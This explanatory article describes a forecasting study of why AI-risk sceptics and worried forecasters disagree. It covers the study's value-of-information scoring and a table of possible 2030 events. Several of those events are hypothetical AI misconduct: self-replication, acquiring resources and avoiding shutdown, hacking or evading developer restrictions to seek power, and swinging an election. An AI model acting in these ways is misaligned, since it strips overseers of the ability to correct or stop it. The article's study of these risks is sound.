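The institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on any of the risks by 2100. This was a weak test, because the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and forecasting a test score two years ahead may have little to do with forecasting humanity's long-term future. A superforecaster who was badly wrong about the Olympiad could still be right that AI won't kill everyone, since the sceptics in the 2023 project expected very capable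 AI and doubted that it would lead to extinction.

### What would change the sceptics' minds

The 2023 project also looked for events before the end of 2030 that would bring the groups' views closer together. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would think a catastrophe was if it happened.

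Rosenberg and colleagues scored the questions by how much a person could expect to learn from the answer. With C for the event and U for the catastrophe, the score is

P(C) × D(C) + P(not-C) × D(not-C)

where D measures how far an answer would shift the forecast:

D(C) = P(U | C) × log[P(U | C) / P(U)] + P(not-U | C) × log[P(not-U | C) / P(not-U)]

D(not-C) is the same with not-C in place of C. In one example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance of an event that would raise her estimate to 28 per cent, and its absence would lower her estimate to 15.7 per cent. The score, using logarithms to base 10, is about 0.0045. This is 2 per cent of the score for an oracle who told her whether the catastrophe will happen, and about the same as the scores of the worried group's better questions.

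The most promising question for narrowing the gap was whether METR, or a similar organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would conclude that the best AI systems can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. In the pair of participants with the median result, Blake, a sceptic, initially put the risk at 0.2 per cent and Yael, who was worried, put it at 22.9, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 per cent and Blake's would barely change. If it didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4. Their combined views give the finding a 22 per cent chance, so they should expect a gap of about 21.7 points afterwards. On the study's own logarithmic measure, the answer would remove about 5 per cent of their disagreement.

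Most of that small gain would come from the worried group becoming a little less worried if years went by without such a finding.

The table gives the median answers for some of the other events. Before considering any of them, the median sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and the median worried participant at 25 per cent.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, sceptics | Risk if it happens, sceptics | Chance, worried | Risk if it happens, worried |
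|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI causes two major disasters, the second larger | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 30% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
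| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |

No single event would take the median sceptic much above 1 per cent. This is partly a matter of logic, because someone at 0.1 per cent who thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance of soon being above 1 per cent should already have a higher estimate. But a move from 0.1 to 1 per cent multiplies the odds by about ten, and a second, independent piece of evidence just as strong would take the sceptic to about 9 per cent. The researchers didn't ask what people would think if several of these events happened, so they may have understated how far events could bring the groups together.

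Each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. The worried participants would lower their estimate of the risk from 25 to 6 per cent if the safety researchers became less worried, but the same change wouldn't affect the median sceptic's estimate. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took such changes as a sign that something important had happened by 2030. If so, each side trusted its own people to recognise an important development, but mostly didn't trust the other side's people to do so.

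### Reading the news against these forecasts

Most of the questions stay open until the end of 2030, but the sceptics' answers already indicate how much a piece of AI news should worry them. Progress in ability should worry them very little. The median sceptic gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would solve a problem such as the Collatz conjecture or one of the Millennium Prize problems, and would have raised their estimate of the risk only from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent if it did. AI that could reliably write long programs without errors would not have changed the estimate. So although the superforecasters had forecast AI's gold-medal performance at the Olympiad badly, it was not the kind of event that these sceptics had said would alarm them.

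The events that would move the sceptics most are also the hardest to establish. An AI system that breaks into somebody's computers would not, by that alone, satisfy the METR question, which requires all three abilities to be shown in realistic conditions and confirmed by an evaluator. The question about disabling a system is much easier to satisfy. The system must have cost at least $10 million, and a single instance of hacking on its own initiative, or of trying to get round its developer's restrictions, counts as seeking power. The developer must then try to disable or destroy it, and a temporary pause might not qualify. Even if everyone agreed that this had happened, the median sceptic's estimate would rise only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

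People may not react as they said they would, either. The worried group first spent about ten minutes on the question about two AI disasters, and its median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37 per cent. After about an hour on a nearly identical question, the median was 17 per cent, below where the group had started. One worried participant thought such disasters would make an existential catastrophe 90 per cent likely. Another said 6 per cent, perhaps because a disaster that people survive could also frighten them into acting. Worried participants had also said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several later lowered them because of new attention from policymakers.

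Alex Lawsen, who commented on the study, also pointed out that sceptics and worried people may answer the same question differently because they imagine different events. Asked about an AI system that resists being shut down, a worried person may picture one that defies governments, while a sceptic pictures one that only technically meets the definition. A sceptic called James had already said that a positive finding from METR might not trouble him, because the abilities could be very weak, the systems might never use them to harm anyone, and the news would probably make people more careful. If METR does report such a finding, both groups will need to know how strong the abilities were before they can compare how it changed their estimates.
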